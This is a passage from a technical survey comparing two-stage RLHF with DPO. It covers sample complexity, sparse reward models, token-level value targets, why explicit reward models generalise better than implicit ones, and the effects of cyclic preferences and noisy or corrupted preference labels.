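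Suppose a prompt has two responses whose true rewards differ by 1, $\beta=1$, and the reference policy chooses each response half the time. In two-stage RLHF, a reward model fitted to $n$ comparisons estimates the difference with a standard error of about $2.26/\sqrt n$. The resulting policy loses about $1/(2n)$ in regularised value on average, or 0.005 after 100 comparisons and 0.00125 after 400. DPO gets the same estimate from the same data, so it produces the same policy with the same loss.

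The same holds for any linear reward model and log-linear policy that use the same features. Apart from the limits on the size of the weights, the reward class then equals the implicit reward class, and the two methods return the same policy from any dataset. Shi and colleagues also note that both methods then need the same number of comparisons. The formulas $\sqrt{d/n}$ and $d/(\beta n)$ would therefore both have to describe the loss of the same policy.

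The KL penalty adds at most $\beta K$ to DPO's unregularised gap, where $K$ is the KL divergence of the best unregularised policy from the reference policy. Ignoring constants, the total is $\beta K+d_P/(\beta n)$, which is lowest at $\beta=\sqrt{d_P/(Kn)}$. With $d_P=1{,}000$, $n=100{,}000$ and $K=1$, the best $\beta$ is 0.1 and the total is 0.2. With the best $\beta$, DPO's gap shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, like RLHF's. RLHF's freedom to set $\beta=0$ also matters less with shared features, because DPO can get arbitrarily close to the result of RLHF with no penalty by using a small enough $\beta$.

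Small values of $\beta$ make DPO harder to train. As $\beta$ falls, the policy's weights must grow in proportion to $1/\beta$ to express the same reward. In the convergence bounds that Nika and colleagues derive for gradient descent, each step multiplies the error in the reward model by $1-1/n$ and the error in DPO by $1-\beta/n$. At $\beta=0.01$, DPO could therefore need about a hundred times as many steps as the reward model. These are worst-case guarantees, and both methods may converge faster.

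The two methods then differ only through $d_R$ and $d_P$. RLHF needs fewer comparisons if the reward takes fewer numbers to describe than the policy does.

### The harder target of a token-by-token policy

As the earlier two-token example showed, a policy has to choose the first token before the rest of the response exists. It therefore needs to know how good each opening is likely to turn out. Let $y_{\le t}$ be the response up to and including token $t$. Adding up the optimal policy's probabilities over all possible completions gives its choice at each step:

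$$\pi^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;e^{\,q^*(x,\,y_{\le t})/\beta}.$$

The function $q^*$ measures the worth of an opening. If $y_t$ ends the response, $q^*$ is the true reward $r^*(x,y)$. Otherwise it depends on the token $s$ that the reference policy would write next:

$$q^*(x,y_{\le t})=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,\,y_{\le t})}\Big[e^{\,q^*(x,\,y_{\le t},\,s)/\beta}\Big].$$

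This recursion starts from finished responses and works back to the first token. For an unfinished response, $q^*$ is a kind of average of the rewards for the ways the reference policy could complete it. It approaches the ordinary average when $\beta$ is large and the best reachable reward when $\beta$ is small. The reward model in RLHF only has to learn $r^*$, while Shi and colleagues point out that the policy in DPO has to learn $q^*$, which depends on both the reward and how the reference policy would continue the response.

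For example, suppose a model answers a factual question with two tokens. The first sets the language and the second gives the answer. People give a correct answer a reward of 1 and an incorrect one 0, whatever the language. The reference policy uses each of four languages equally often, but it answers much more accurately in some than in others.

| Language | Reference policy's accuracy | $q^*$ at $\beta=1$ | Optimal probability at $\beta=1$ | $q^*$ at $\beta=0.1$ | Optimal probability at $\beta=0.1$ |
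|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 0.93 | 39% | 0.99 | 60% |
| French | 50% | 0.62 | 28% | 0.93 | 33% |
| Welsh | 10% | 0.16 | 18% | 0.77 | 6.6% |
| Latin | 1% | 0.02 | 15% | 0.54 | 0.7% |

A reward model needs one weight, on the feature "the answer is correct". The policy can use the same weight for its second token, but it also needs a separate preference for each language, even though the reward does not depend on language. With 1,000 languages, the reward model would still need one weight, while the policy could need another 999. Changing the reference policy, for example by improving its Welsh, would change the policy's target but not the reward.

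DPO cannot avoid this by learning only the second token. Suppose at $\beta=1$ the policy chooses the second token optimally but still picks languages as the reference policy does. The implicit reward for a correct answer is then $1-q^*$, which is 0.07 in English and 0.98 in Latin. These rewards imply that people prefer a correct Latin answer to a correct English one 71% of the time, when they are actually indifferent. To remove the error, DPO has to learn from comparisons how much each opening is worth.

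This extra knowledge can be useful because it shows which parts of a response help to earn the reward, but learning it takes more data. Developers may also want a policy model large enough to represent the optimal policy, and Shi and colleagues note that the additional weights increase the number of comparisons needed. A pretrained network might need fewer comparisons if it already has some internal measure of how well it can answer in each language, since DPO could then learn one weight on that measure instead of a thousand separate preferences.

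### A two-token task with a sparse reward

Shi and colleagues turn this argument into a theorem with a task that gives the two models the same features and the same number of weights. A response consists of tokens $a$ and $b$, and its true reward is

$$r^*(a,b)=\beta\,w^\top\psi(a)+\beta\,\psi_1(a,b).$$

The vector $\psi(a)$ contains $d$ features of the first token, and $\psi_1(a,b)$ is the first feature of the whole pair. The weight vector $w$ is sparse, with only $k$ of its $d$ entries nonzero. Reward-model training that uses this sparsity can focus on finding the few important features.

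The pair's feature has a special form, $\psi_1(a,b)=\psi_1(b)+u^\top\psi(a)$, where $u$ is a dense vector with many non-zero entries. The reference policy chooses the second token without regard to the first. Averaging over the second token then gives

$$q^*(a)=\beta\,(w+u)^\top\psi(a)+\text{constant}.$$

The reward model therefore has to learn the sparse vector $w$, because the feature $\psi_1(a,b)$ already supplies $u$. The policy has to learn the dense vector $w+u$. The term $u^\top\psi(a)$ is the same for every second token, so normalisation cancels it there, and the policy has to learn $u$ again at the first token.

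Labellers compare responses that repeat a single token, such as $aa$ and $a'a'$. Both models receive the correct weights for the second token, so only the $d$ weights for the first are unknown. The theorem measures error by the average squared difference between true and learned reward differences on the $n$ pairs in the dataset. Ignoring constants and the terms for the probability of failure, Theorem 10 gives these orders:

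| Method | Estimator | Order of squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Best fit with at most $k$ non-zero weights ($\ell_0$) | at most $k\log d/n$ |
| Reward model | Fit with a penalty on the sum of absolute weights ($\ell_1$) | at most $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$ |
| DPO | Maximum likelihood | at most $d/n$ |
| DPO | Any estimator | at least $d/n$, once $n$ is of order $d^2$ or more |

The $\ell_0$ estimator has the better guarantee but is hard to compute. With $d=1{,}000$ and $k=10$, a direct search would have to fit a model to each of about $2.6\times10^{23}$ sets of ten features. The $\ell_0$ estimator also requires $k$ to be known. The $\ell_1$ estimator adds a penalty to the usual loss, equal to $\gamma$ times the sum of the absolute weights. This penalty pushes unimportant weights to exactly zero, and ordinary convex optimisation can find the solution.

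The reward model's advantage depends on using one of these estimators. With plain maximum likelihood, it would have to fit $d$ free weights to the same labels, and its error would also be of order $d/n$.

### When the bounds separate the methods

An upper bound for the reward model proves an advantage only where it lies below the lower bound for DPO. For the $\ell_1$ estimator, this requires

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\log d}{n}}<\frac dn,\qquad\text{or}\qquad n<\frac{d^2}{k\log d}.$$

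With $d=1{,}000$ and $k=10$, the limit is about 14,500 comparisons. The table shows the three orders at several dataset sizes, again without constants.

| Comparisons | DPO, $d/n$ | Reward model, $\ell_1$ | Reward model, $\ell_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.26 | 0.069 |
| 14,500 | 0.069 | 0.069 | 0.0048 |
| 100,000 | 0.010 | 0.026 | 0.00069 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0083 | 0.000069 |

DPO's lower bound, however, applies only from about $d^2$ comparisons, which is a million here. By then the $\ell_1$ bound is eight times as large as DPO's error. So the bounds don't establish a difference between the methods at any sample size where the theorem proves both. The $\ell_1$ reward model may still do as well as DPO or better there, because its actual error may be far below the bound.

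An earlier version of the paper had only the $\ell_1$ bound, and its lower bound for DPO began at about $d$ comparisons. Together, these bounds would have given the reward model a proven advantage between about 1,000 and 14,500 comparisons. But the lower bound assumed that the trace of the inverse covariance matrix is of order $d$, and the trace is at least of order $d^2$ when feature vectors have bounded length, as in the setting of Nika and colleagues. The version published at ICML 2026 corrects the condition and adds the $\ell_0$ bound, which is smaller than DPO's error at every dataset size by a factor of $d/(k\log d)$, or about 14 in the example.

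A practical $\ell_1$ estimator can probably match the $\ell_0$ error rate. The published version assumes that the comparisons cover all directions about equally, so each feature difference has an average square of order $1/d$. Label noise then adds only about $\sqrt{\log d/(dn)}$ to each entry of the gradient at the true weights. The theorem sets the penalty weight $\gamma$ to about $\sqrt{\log d/n}$, which is $\sqrt d$ times larger than the noise requires. If $\gamma$ is reduced to the noise level, the standard proof for $\ell_1$ estimators gives a squared error of order $\gamma^2kd=k\log d/n$, which matches $\ell_0$. So the reward model's advantage in this task does not seem to depend on an impractical search.

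### From reward error to policy value

Theorem 11 extends the comparison to the regularised value. With the $\ell_0$ reward model, RLHF loses at most order $\sqrt{kd\log d/n}$, while DPO loses at least order $d^2/n$ once $n$ is of order $d^2$. Ignoring constants, for $d=1{,}000$ and $k=10$, RLHF's upper bound would be below DPO's lower bound between one million and about 14.5 million comparisons. With the $\ell_1$ reward model, RLHF's upper bound is of order $(k\log d/n)^{1/4}\sqrt d$, which would be below DPO's lower bound only with fewer than about 244,000 comparisons, where DPO's bound does not yet apply.

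The order $d^2/n$ seems too high, though. The proof multiplies the squared error in the policy's weights by a curvature constant assumed to be independent of $d$. This constant is at most the smallest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix under a policy. If every feature vector has length at most $L$, the eigenvalues sum to at most $L^2$, so the smallest is at most $L^2/d$. Including this factor lowers DPO's guaranteed loss to order $d/n$, which is below RLHF's upper bound throughout the range where it applies.

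The conclusion still holds if RLHF's bound also uses the squared error. Near the optimum, both methods lose value in proportion to the squared error in the reward. If the features of the policy's own responses vary about as much as those of the responses in the dataset, the losses have the same orders as the errors in Theorem 10, which are $k\log d/n$ for RLHF and $d/n$ for DPO. In the example, DPO would then lose about 14 times as much value as RLHF, or need about 14 times as many comparisons to match it.

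### Whether DPO can exploit sparsity

Adding an ordinary $\ell_1$ penalty to DPO would not help in this task, because the penalty pushes the policy's weights towards zero and most of the correct weights, $w+u$, are not zero.

A better penalty would push them towards $u$ instead. The target differs from $u$ only by the sparse vector $w$, so DPO would again have to find only $k$ important entries. Shi and colleagues prove their bounds for estimators that assume a sparse difference from some known vector, but use them only for the reward model. With this penalty, DPO's training problem would be identical to the reward model's. The two methods would learn the same reward differences from the same data, and the gap in Theorem 10 would disappear.

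The lower bound for "any estimator" does not contradict this, because its proof allows $w+u$ to be any vector of limited length. The bound therefore covers only estimators that ignore the information about $u$ in the second-token features, and the reward model uses those features. Anyone who knows the features and the reference policy can calculate $u$ without comparisons, by averaging over the possible second tokens.

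The calculation is much harder for real responses, because developers would have to estimate $q^*$ by averaging over all the ways the reference policy might continue each opening, rather than over a single token. In the example with four languages, they could ask the reference policy many questions in each language and measure how often it is right. They would also need to know how much people value correct answers, which corresponds to the second-token weights that the two-token task supplies in advance. A simpler option is to fit a sparse reward model and then train the policy to match its scores, as in reward distillation described earlier, but this gives up DPO's main convenience, which is that it needs no separate reward model.

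### How much of this applies to language models

The task is deliberately artificial. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their model of the policy is specific and that they tailored the estimators to the task, and their theorems do not extend directly to responses of three or more tokens. Their policy applies a separate weight vector at each position to fixed features of the text so far, including the candidate token. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) analyses a form closer to real language models, in which the network turns the preceding text into a vector and multiplies it by a matrix with one row for each token. In such a model, whether a reward is sparse depends on the features the network has learned, and the policy's target need not be dense, whereas the vector $u$ makes it dense here.

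The argument for sparse rewards is that people often judge by a few criteria. Shi and colleagues give the examples of choosing a phone mainly by price and a film by a few of its qualities. They also cite a measurement on a pretrained reward model with frozen features, in which an effective fine-tuned version used only 4.2% to 7.5% of the weights. Rewards might also have other simple structure, such as depending on a few combinations of many features.

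Those percentages suggest a smaller advantage than the example with ten features in a thousand. For a model with 4,096 features, a common size for language models with eight billion parameters, the factor $d/(k\log d)$ is 2.9 if the reward uses 4.2% of them and 1.6 if it uses 7.5%. At a fixed percentage, the factor also falls slowly as models grow, because $\log d$ increases. The bounds omit constants, which could easily have a larger effect than this, in either direction.

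Shi and colleagues also trained GPT-2 Large on between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons and found that an explicit reward model judged responses more accurately than DPO's implicit reward when data were scarce. This fits the claim that DPO needs more comparisons, but they trained both models with the ordinary logistic loss, without the sparse estimators that the theorem relies on. Sparsity, at least as the theorem describes it, is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference.

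## Why explicit reward models often judge unseen responses better

A DPO policy can rank two responses by their implicit rewards, just as a separately trained, or explicit, reward model ranks them by its scores. Explicit reward models are usually more accurate on responses unlike those in the training data, even when both models start from the same network and learn from the same comparisons. There are two competing explanations for this gap.

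### How large the gap is

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) made an early systematic comparison of the two kinds of judge. They trained both kinds from three language models (Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B) on each of three preference datasets, then tested each judge on new pairs from its own dataset and on five other datasets. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the three models.

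| Training data | Same dataset, implicit | Same dataset, explicit | Other datasets, implicit | Other datasets, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 79.0 | 77.7 | 62.0 | 64.0 |
| HH-RLHF | 72.3 | 71.6 | 63.1 | 66.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 78.8 | 80.5 | 65.4 | 67.9 |

Both reward models fitted their training data about equally well. On new pairs from the same dataset, the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of runs, so neither had a clear advantage. On the other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate in more than 90% of runs.

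Lin and colleagues also changed prompts and responses separately. In one test, models trained on summaries of Reddit posts ranked summaries of news articles. In another, the prompts still came from UltraFeedback but a newer model wrote the responses. The implicit reward did worse than the explicit one in both. Across the five shifted settings, its accuracy was 3 percentage points lower on average and 7 points lower at most.

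The implicit reward sometimes did better. When Gemma-2B was trained on Chatbot Arena, its implicit reward scored 60.1% on RewardBench, a test suite for reward models, against 56.3% for the explicit model. With either of the other two datasets, the explicit model scored about 6 or 7 points higher.

Later studies also found a gap, but its size varies. Razin and colleagues found one even on new pairs from the training dataset, where explicit models reached 75.2% accuracy and implicit rewards 64.6%. They used only 2,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, far fewer than Lin and colleagues, which may explain why the two studies' results differ. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle diverse preferences, the implicit reward of a DPO-trained Llama model averaged 55.4, while four explicit models of similar size scored between 61.9 and 70.0. However, these models learned from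 different data, which could account for much of the gap.

### Simple rewards and a narrower search

Swamy and colleagues start from the observation that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. In a maze, for example, a reward model only has to recognise a path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but a policy has to choose the right turn at every point.

If the reward behind people's choices is simple, a reward model can learn it from relatively few comparisons. Reinforcement learning then finds the best policy for that reward. Two-stage RLHF therefore searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO searches among all the policies the network can express.

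This explanation needs a further assumption, because Swamy and colleagues also proved that the two methods return the same policy when their reward classes are equal. Each explicit reward then has one matching implicit reward, so neither method searches a smaller set. The advantage must come from training that tends to find simple functions first, as many researchers believe gradient descent does in large networks. Such training could find a simple reward sooner than the more complicated policy that is optimal for it.

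Their experiments used Pythia language models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and about 93,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They trained every policy with DPO to rule out differences between training algorithms. The offline policies learned directly from the human comparisons. For the online policies, they first trained a reward model on those comparisons, starting from the same checkpoint. The current policy then wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest formed a new pair for DPO.

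GPT-4o preferred the online policies' summaries more often, even when offline DPO had a second pass through its data. A round of online training also improved a finished offline policy without new human labels. When Swamy and colleagues reduced the number of human comparisons, the online policy's lead stayed at about 10 to 12 percentage points. Their explanation implies that the lead should disappear with enough data, but they saw no sign of this at the dataset sizes they tried. They suggest that learning the policy fully would take far more comparisons than the dataset contains.

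The judges were also compared directly, and the explicit reward model predicted held-out comparisons best. A policy's summed log-probabilities, without a reference policy, came second, and DPO's implicit reward came last. The order was the same when the judges were used to choose the best summary from a large enough set.

Part of this difference may come from the training settings. The explicit model's learning rate was ten times that of the other two judges, and all three were trained for one pass through the data. Swamy and colleagues chose the lower rate because it produced better DPO policies, but that rate may have left the implicit judges less well fitted.

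### Other explanations for the gap between policies

Swamy and colleagues considered five other reasons why online training might produce better policies.

| Proposed reason | Test or argument | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback on the policy's own responses is more useful | The labels come from a reward model trained on the old comparisons | Sampling adds no information about preferences |
| DPO fails to stay close to the reference policy | Both methods used the same regulariser | The gap remained |
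| Extra samples make training easier | Summaries of more posts nearly tripled the online training set | Win rates barely improved |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | All the summaries came from one policy, with labels from GPT-4o | Online training still improved a finished DPO policy |
| Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses | Judges ranked both familiar and new kinds of response | Reward models did better on both, which left the cause unexplained |

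The argument against the first reason is weak because new samples can help even when they add no information. As the earlier examples of online DPO showed, they can do so by changing which errors the loss penalises.

The test with summaries from a single policy also fits Swamy and colleagues' explanation poorly. When online training started from the reference policy, it only matched offline DPO on this data. They expected this, since the reward model was relabelling the kind of summaries that GPT-4o had already labelled. But the reward was presumably no harder to learn than before, so by their explanation, learning it first should still have helped.

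### Making checking as hard as writing

If RLHF performs better because checking a response is easier than writing one, its advantage should shrink on tasks where the two are about equally hard. Swamy and colleagues tested this on two such tasks.

In the first experiment, models wrote two-word summaries. A policy hardly has to plan ahead to write two words, so its task is closer to scoring a finished answer. GPT-4o wrote the training pairs and chose the better summary in each. Online training raised the offline policy's win rate by at most about 1%, much less than with full summaries.

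The second task used a more complicated reward. It replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a score for how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with one that a person wrote. A perfect reward model would have to encode the human summary of every post, and a policy that encoded those summaries could reproduce them. Online training did not improve the score. A second pass of offline DPO raised it slightly, so the policy had not reached its limit.

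Swamy and colleagues predicted both results, but the ROUGE-L result has another plausible cause. A reward model has no access to the human summary of a post it has never seen, so its scores may have been inaccurate. Any theory in which RLHF depends on an accurate reward model would then predict the same result.

Checking is not always easy for a model of the policy's size. In an experiment in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model learned to evaluate its own answers to mathematical questions. It had limited success as a judge, and training a policy on its verdicts brought no improvement. The paper concludes that the judge needs to be more capable than the policy. In Swamy and colleagues' summarisation experiments, by contrast, even reward models much smaller than the policy worked well. The judge in the mathematical experiment was a language model that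 evaluated answers in text, so ordinary reward models may not fail in the same way.

### How implicit rewards depend on exact wording

Razin and colleagues propose a different cause. They argue that an implicit reward relies more on wording than on meaning because it adds up scores for the particular tokens in the response, whereas an explicit reward model computes its score from the final hidden state.

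To show this, they calculate how one gradient step on a training pair changes the reward of another response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$. They keep the hidden states $h$ fixed and train only the last layer. For an explicit model, the change is proportional to

$$\big\langle h(\bar x,\bar y),\; h(x,y_w)-h(x,y_l)\big\rangle.$$

The new response's reward rises if its hidden state is more closely aligned with the winner's than with the loser's. Language models tend to give texts with similar meanings similar hidden states, so the reward model can generalise to new wording.

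For an implicit reward, the change depends on every combination of a token $a$ in the new response and a token $b$ in a training response. Let $p$ and $q$ be the next-token probabilities at the positions of $a$ and $b$. The step multiplies the similarity of the hidden states at those positions by

$$c(a,b)=\mathbf 1[a=b]-q(a)-p(b)+\sum_v p(v)\,q(v),$$

where $\mathbf 1[a=b]$ is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. It adds the results for the winner and subtracts those for the loser. The coefficient is positive for identical tokens but can be negative for different tokens that fit the same place, such as synonyms.

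For example, suppose a model answers a question with one word, choosing "yes" and "sure" 40% of the time each and "no" and "never" 10% each. People prefer "yes" to "no", and the model takes one training step on this pair. In arbitrary units, the implicit reward of "yes" rises by 0.7 and that of "no" falls by 1.3. The rewards of "sure" and "never" both fall by 0.3, so the model has learned nothing about which of them is better. An explicit reward model would learn to prefer "sure" if the hidden state for "sure" were more like the one for "yes".

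Razin and colleagues prove that this failure persists throughout training if each response is a single token and the hidden states stay fixed. The implicit reward remains at 50% accuracy, the same as guessing, on pairs of words absent from the training responses. An explicit reward model can rank these pairs correctly if the hidden states separate good responses from bad ones in a consistent direction. The 50% result does not hold exactly in ordinary training, which also changes the hidden states.

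All the models' weights were trained in these experiments. In a small test, the preferred responses agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed. Explicit and implicit reward models both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still 100% accurate, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time.

This is far worse than guessing, and the wording may explain why. Both preferred paraphrases begin with "My response would be", while two of the four rejected responses in training begin with "My judgement". An implicit reward that had learned to penalise an opening "My" would rank the paraphrases the wrong way round. This fits the theory, but with so few phrases the test provides little evidence of how often such reversals occur in real data.

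The main experiments used six language models with one to eight billion parameters. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. RewardMATH is a dataset of solutions to mathematical problems.

| Training data | Test responses | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same dataset | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | Same dataset, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
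| RewardMATH | Same dataset | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another dataset | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | General chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The explicit models did better when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same, while the implicit rewards did as well or better when the subject changed. Razin and colleagues leave the reason open. The pattern may not be general. When Lin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on UltraFeedback, the explicit model scored 83.0% on RewardBench's reasoning tasks and the implicit reward 71.7%.

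Razin and colleagues also tested two other differences between explicit and implicit reward models. They gave an explicit model the average of the hidden states over the whole response instead of the final hidden state, and they removed the reference policy from an implicit reward. Neither change altered the overall pattern. They then asked a language model whether each response was correct and used the probability of "Yes" as the reward. This reward was also more accurate than the implicit reward on paraphrased and translated responses, at 66.6%. The language model uses the same kind of output layer as a policy, but it reads the response instead of adding up the probabilities of its tokens.

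### Judging without being able to write

Razin and colleagues prove that a DPO policy can learn to recognise good answers without learning to produce them. Some researchers had suggested that it must learn both, and that this makes implicit rewards less accurate. Suppose a policy is made by multiplying the reference probability of every correct answer by $e^{\delta/\beta}$ and then rescaling. The implicit reward of every correct answer is then exactly $\delta$ higher than that of every incorrect one, so it ranks them perfectly. But the total probability of a correct answer has grown by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta=\beta$, if the reference model was right once in a billion attempts, the new policy would be right less than three times in a billion.

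One test of this used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Checking a route is easy, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every large network. After Pythia-1B was trained on 1,000 comparisons, the implicit reward identified the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, against 98.0% for the explicit model. The policy used to compute the implicit reward produced no valid routes when asked to write one.

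This is strong evidence that a model can judge responses well without being able to write good ones. It is weaker evidence against Swamy and colleagues, whose claim is about how much data a policy needs to learn the optimal behaviour for a reward. As the example with four languages showed, a token-by-token policy has to learn how promising each opening is. If almost no opening leads to a correct answer, there is little to learn about openings, and the policy can make most of its adjustments near the end of the response. The Hamiltonian task was probably like this, since the policy never produced a valid route. The policy would have more to learn about openings on tasks where the reference policy often succeeds after some and rarely after others.

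### What would separate the two explanations

The two explanations are partly compatible because Swamy and colleagues mainly want to explain why RLHF produces better policies, while Razin and colleagues want to explain why explicit reward models judge better. Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of writing may contribute to the difference between policies, and suggest that reliance on wording may too. The explanations conflict directly over judging accuracy, because Swamy and colleagues also attribute the lower accuracy of implicit rewards to a policy being harder to learn than a reward.

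Very short responses could help decide between the two explanations. With one-token answers, Swamy and colleagues expect the reward and the policy to be equally hard to learn, so the gap should disappear. Razin and colleagues' theorem implies that implicit rewards can still fail on unseen words. The small improvement on two-word summaries seems to favour Swamy and colleagues' explanation, but they reported only policy quality on that task. Comparing explicit and implicit reward models on summaries made of new words would be a more direct test.

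A fuller experiment could vary wording and difficulty separately. In the example with four languages, researchers could make the reference policy equally accurate in every language or much more accurate in some. If the problem is learning the value of each opening, implicit rewards should need more comparisons only when accuracy varies, even if the test uses familiar words. If the problem is wording, implicit rewards should fail on new synonyms in both versions. The researchers would also need to train policies with RLHF and DPO in each version, because whatever makes implicit rewards judge poorly may have little effect on the policies.

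Lin and colleagues tested how the choice of judge affects a policy. They trained Gemma-2B with iterative DPO, using either an explicit reward model or DPO's implicit reward to label the new responses. On AlpacaEval, offline DPO had a length-corrected win rate of 10.1% against GPT-4. After two further rounds, the win rate was 13.9% with the explicit judge and 11.1% with the implicit one. This was one small model on one benchmark, and the result does not show why the explicit judge produced a better policy.

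But higher accuracy does not guarantee a better policy. In He and colleagues' experiment, DPO's win rate fell as its accuracy rose. In the canteen example with two menus, RLHF used a rating that ranked every pair of dishes correctly and still kept the worse menu.

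## When human preferences do not follow the Bradley–Terry model

Both methods assume that the probability of a person preferring one response to another is the sigmoid of the difference in the responses' rewards. The failures described so far come from limited models or limited data, and can occur even when this assumption holds. If people choose in some other way, or if the labels record their choices wrongly, the comparisons may fit no reward function, or may fit one that does not match what people want. A larger network does not solve either problem, and the resulting errors are mostly the same for both methods.

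### Why both methods learn the same wrong reward

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, prove that RLHF and DPO have the same optimal policy whether or not preferences follow Bradley–Terry. They assume unrestricted models and a finite best-fitting reward (Proposition 4). As in Shi and colleagues' result for equal classes, the policies match because both methods minimise the same loss over the same set of functions.

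Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that fitting a reward model is a projection weighted by pair counts, of the same kind as the one described earlier for DPO. The projection matches the observed choice probabilities as closely as possible and does not use the true reward.

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, give an exact condition for some reward to fit. Let $f(y,y')=\log\frac{p^*(y\succ y')}{1-p^*(y\succ y')}$ be the log-odds of preferring $y$ to $y'$. Under Bradley–Terry this equals the difference in reward, so the log-odds around any three responses must cancel:

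$$f(y_1,y_2)+f(y_2,y_3)+f(y_3,y_1)=0.$$

Cyclic preferences break this condition. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each about 73% of the time (log-odds of 1). The log-odds around the cycle sum to 3, but the Bradley–Terry model requires them to sum to 0. If each pair is compared equally often, the best-fitting reward is the same for A, B and C, and both methods return the reference policy. This reward predicts 50% for every pair, so the average loss is 0.111 higher than with the true probabilities, however large the network is. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains such cycles as the result of different attributes deciding different comparisons.

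Which pairs labellers compare now matters for both methods, even with unrestricted models. If labellers never compare C with A, the best fit puts A one point above B and B one point above C. It predicts that people prefer A to C 88% of the time, but they do so 27% of the time.

A learned reward is not necessarily meaningful just because the preference data follow the Bradley–Terry model. Developers sometimes take every winner from a strong model and every loser from a weak one. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the winner and loser are drawn independently, the data follow Bradley–Terry exactly, with a reward equal to the log of the strong model's probability divided by the weak model's. If the strong model opens 30% of its responses with a greeting, the weak model opens 10% with one, and the models are otherwise identical, a greeting raises the learned reward by 1.35.

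### Random label errors

If coin flips replace a fraction $\gamma$ of the labels and the true reward difference is $\Delta r$, the better response wins with probability $(1-\gamma)\,\sigma(\Delta r)+\gamma/2$. Both methods fit the log-odds of this probability. With $\gamma=0.1$ and $\Delta r=2$, the winning probability falls from 88.1% to 84.3%, and both methods learn a reward difference of 1.68.

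The table shows the effect on a policy that chooses between two responses, when the reference policy gives both equal probability and $\beta=1$. The calculations are original and apply equally to RLHF and DPO.

| Labels replaced | Learned difference | Loss of regularised value | Loss of expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.83 | 0.0017 | 0.038 |
| 10% | 1.68 | 0.0064 | 0.076 |
| 20% | 1.42 | 0.0237 | 0.152 |

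Random labelling errors preserve the order of the responses but shrink large differences more than small ones. If three responses have rewards of 0, 2 and 4 and 10% of labels are coin flips, the log-odds are 1.68 for each neighbouring pair but only 2.65 for the outer pair. The triangle condition requires 3.36, the sum of the neighbouring log-odds, so it fails even though nobody's preferences are cyclic. If each pair is compared equally often, both methods fit a gap of 1.53 between neighbouring responses.

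Developers who know $\gamma$ can remove the bias from both methods. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) studies labels that people deliberately randomise to protect their privacy. It replaces each label $z$, coded as 1 or 0, with $(z-\gamma/2)/(1-\gamma)$ in the logistic loss. In the example, this turns the average label of 0.843 back into 0.881, so the learned difference is 2 again.

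### Does RLHF suffer less from label errors?

Guo's (2026) doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon*, claims that RLHF has a large advantage here. Theorem 3.7 states that the DPO policy falls short of the optimum by at least order $\gamma$, and the RLHF policy by at most order $\gamma^2$. The theorem assumes that the reward class contains a function within order $\gamma^2$ of the true reward, which holds if the reward network is wide enough.

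Guo gives the argument in a short passage after the theorem, and the thesis's appendix of extended proofs does not cover it. For DPO, Guo uses the coin-flip formula above and correctly finds an error of order $\gamma$ in the learned reward. For RLHF, Guo argues that a rich reward class absorbs this error. But the assumption guarantees only that the class contains a nearly correct reward, and maximum likelihood does not select it, because the reward model learns from the same corrupted labels with the same loss. In the example, the average loss is lower at a reward difference of 1.68 (0.435) than at the true difference of 2 (0.441). A wider network can match the corrupted probabilities more closely, which brings the learned difference nearer to 1.68.

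The effect of a reward error on policy loss also depends on how one measures performance. For both methods, the loss of regularised value is proportional to the square of a small reward error, as shown earlier, while the loss of expected reward is proportional to the error itself. In the table, doubling the noise therefore roughly quadruples the loss of regularised value but only doubles the loss of expected reward.

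Guo's simulations with 500 items show an advantage for RLHF. Without noise, both methods earned an expected reward of about 0.94. At $\gamma=0.1$, DPO earned 0.82, while RLHF earned 0.89 with the widest reward model and 0.83 with the narrowest. Limited data or incomplete training might explain this gap, but the argument for Theorem 3.7 does not.

Deliberate corruption is harder to correct than random errors. Zhou and colleagues also consider an adversary who inspects the dataset and changes a fraction $\alpha$ of the labels. When the classes of linear rewards and log-linear policies contain the truth, they reduce RLHF and DPO to the same logistic regression. Their general error bounds for both methods include a term of order $\sqrt\alpha$ that does not shrink with more data. If the corruption happens after the privacy noise is added, the correction for that noise magnifies the false labels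 too, by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

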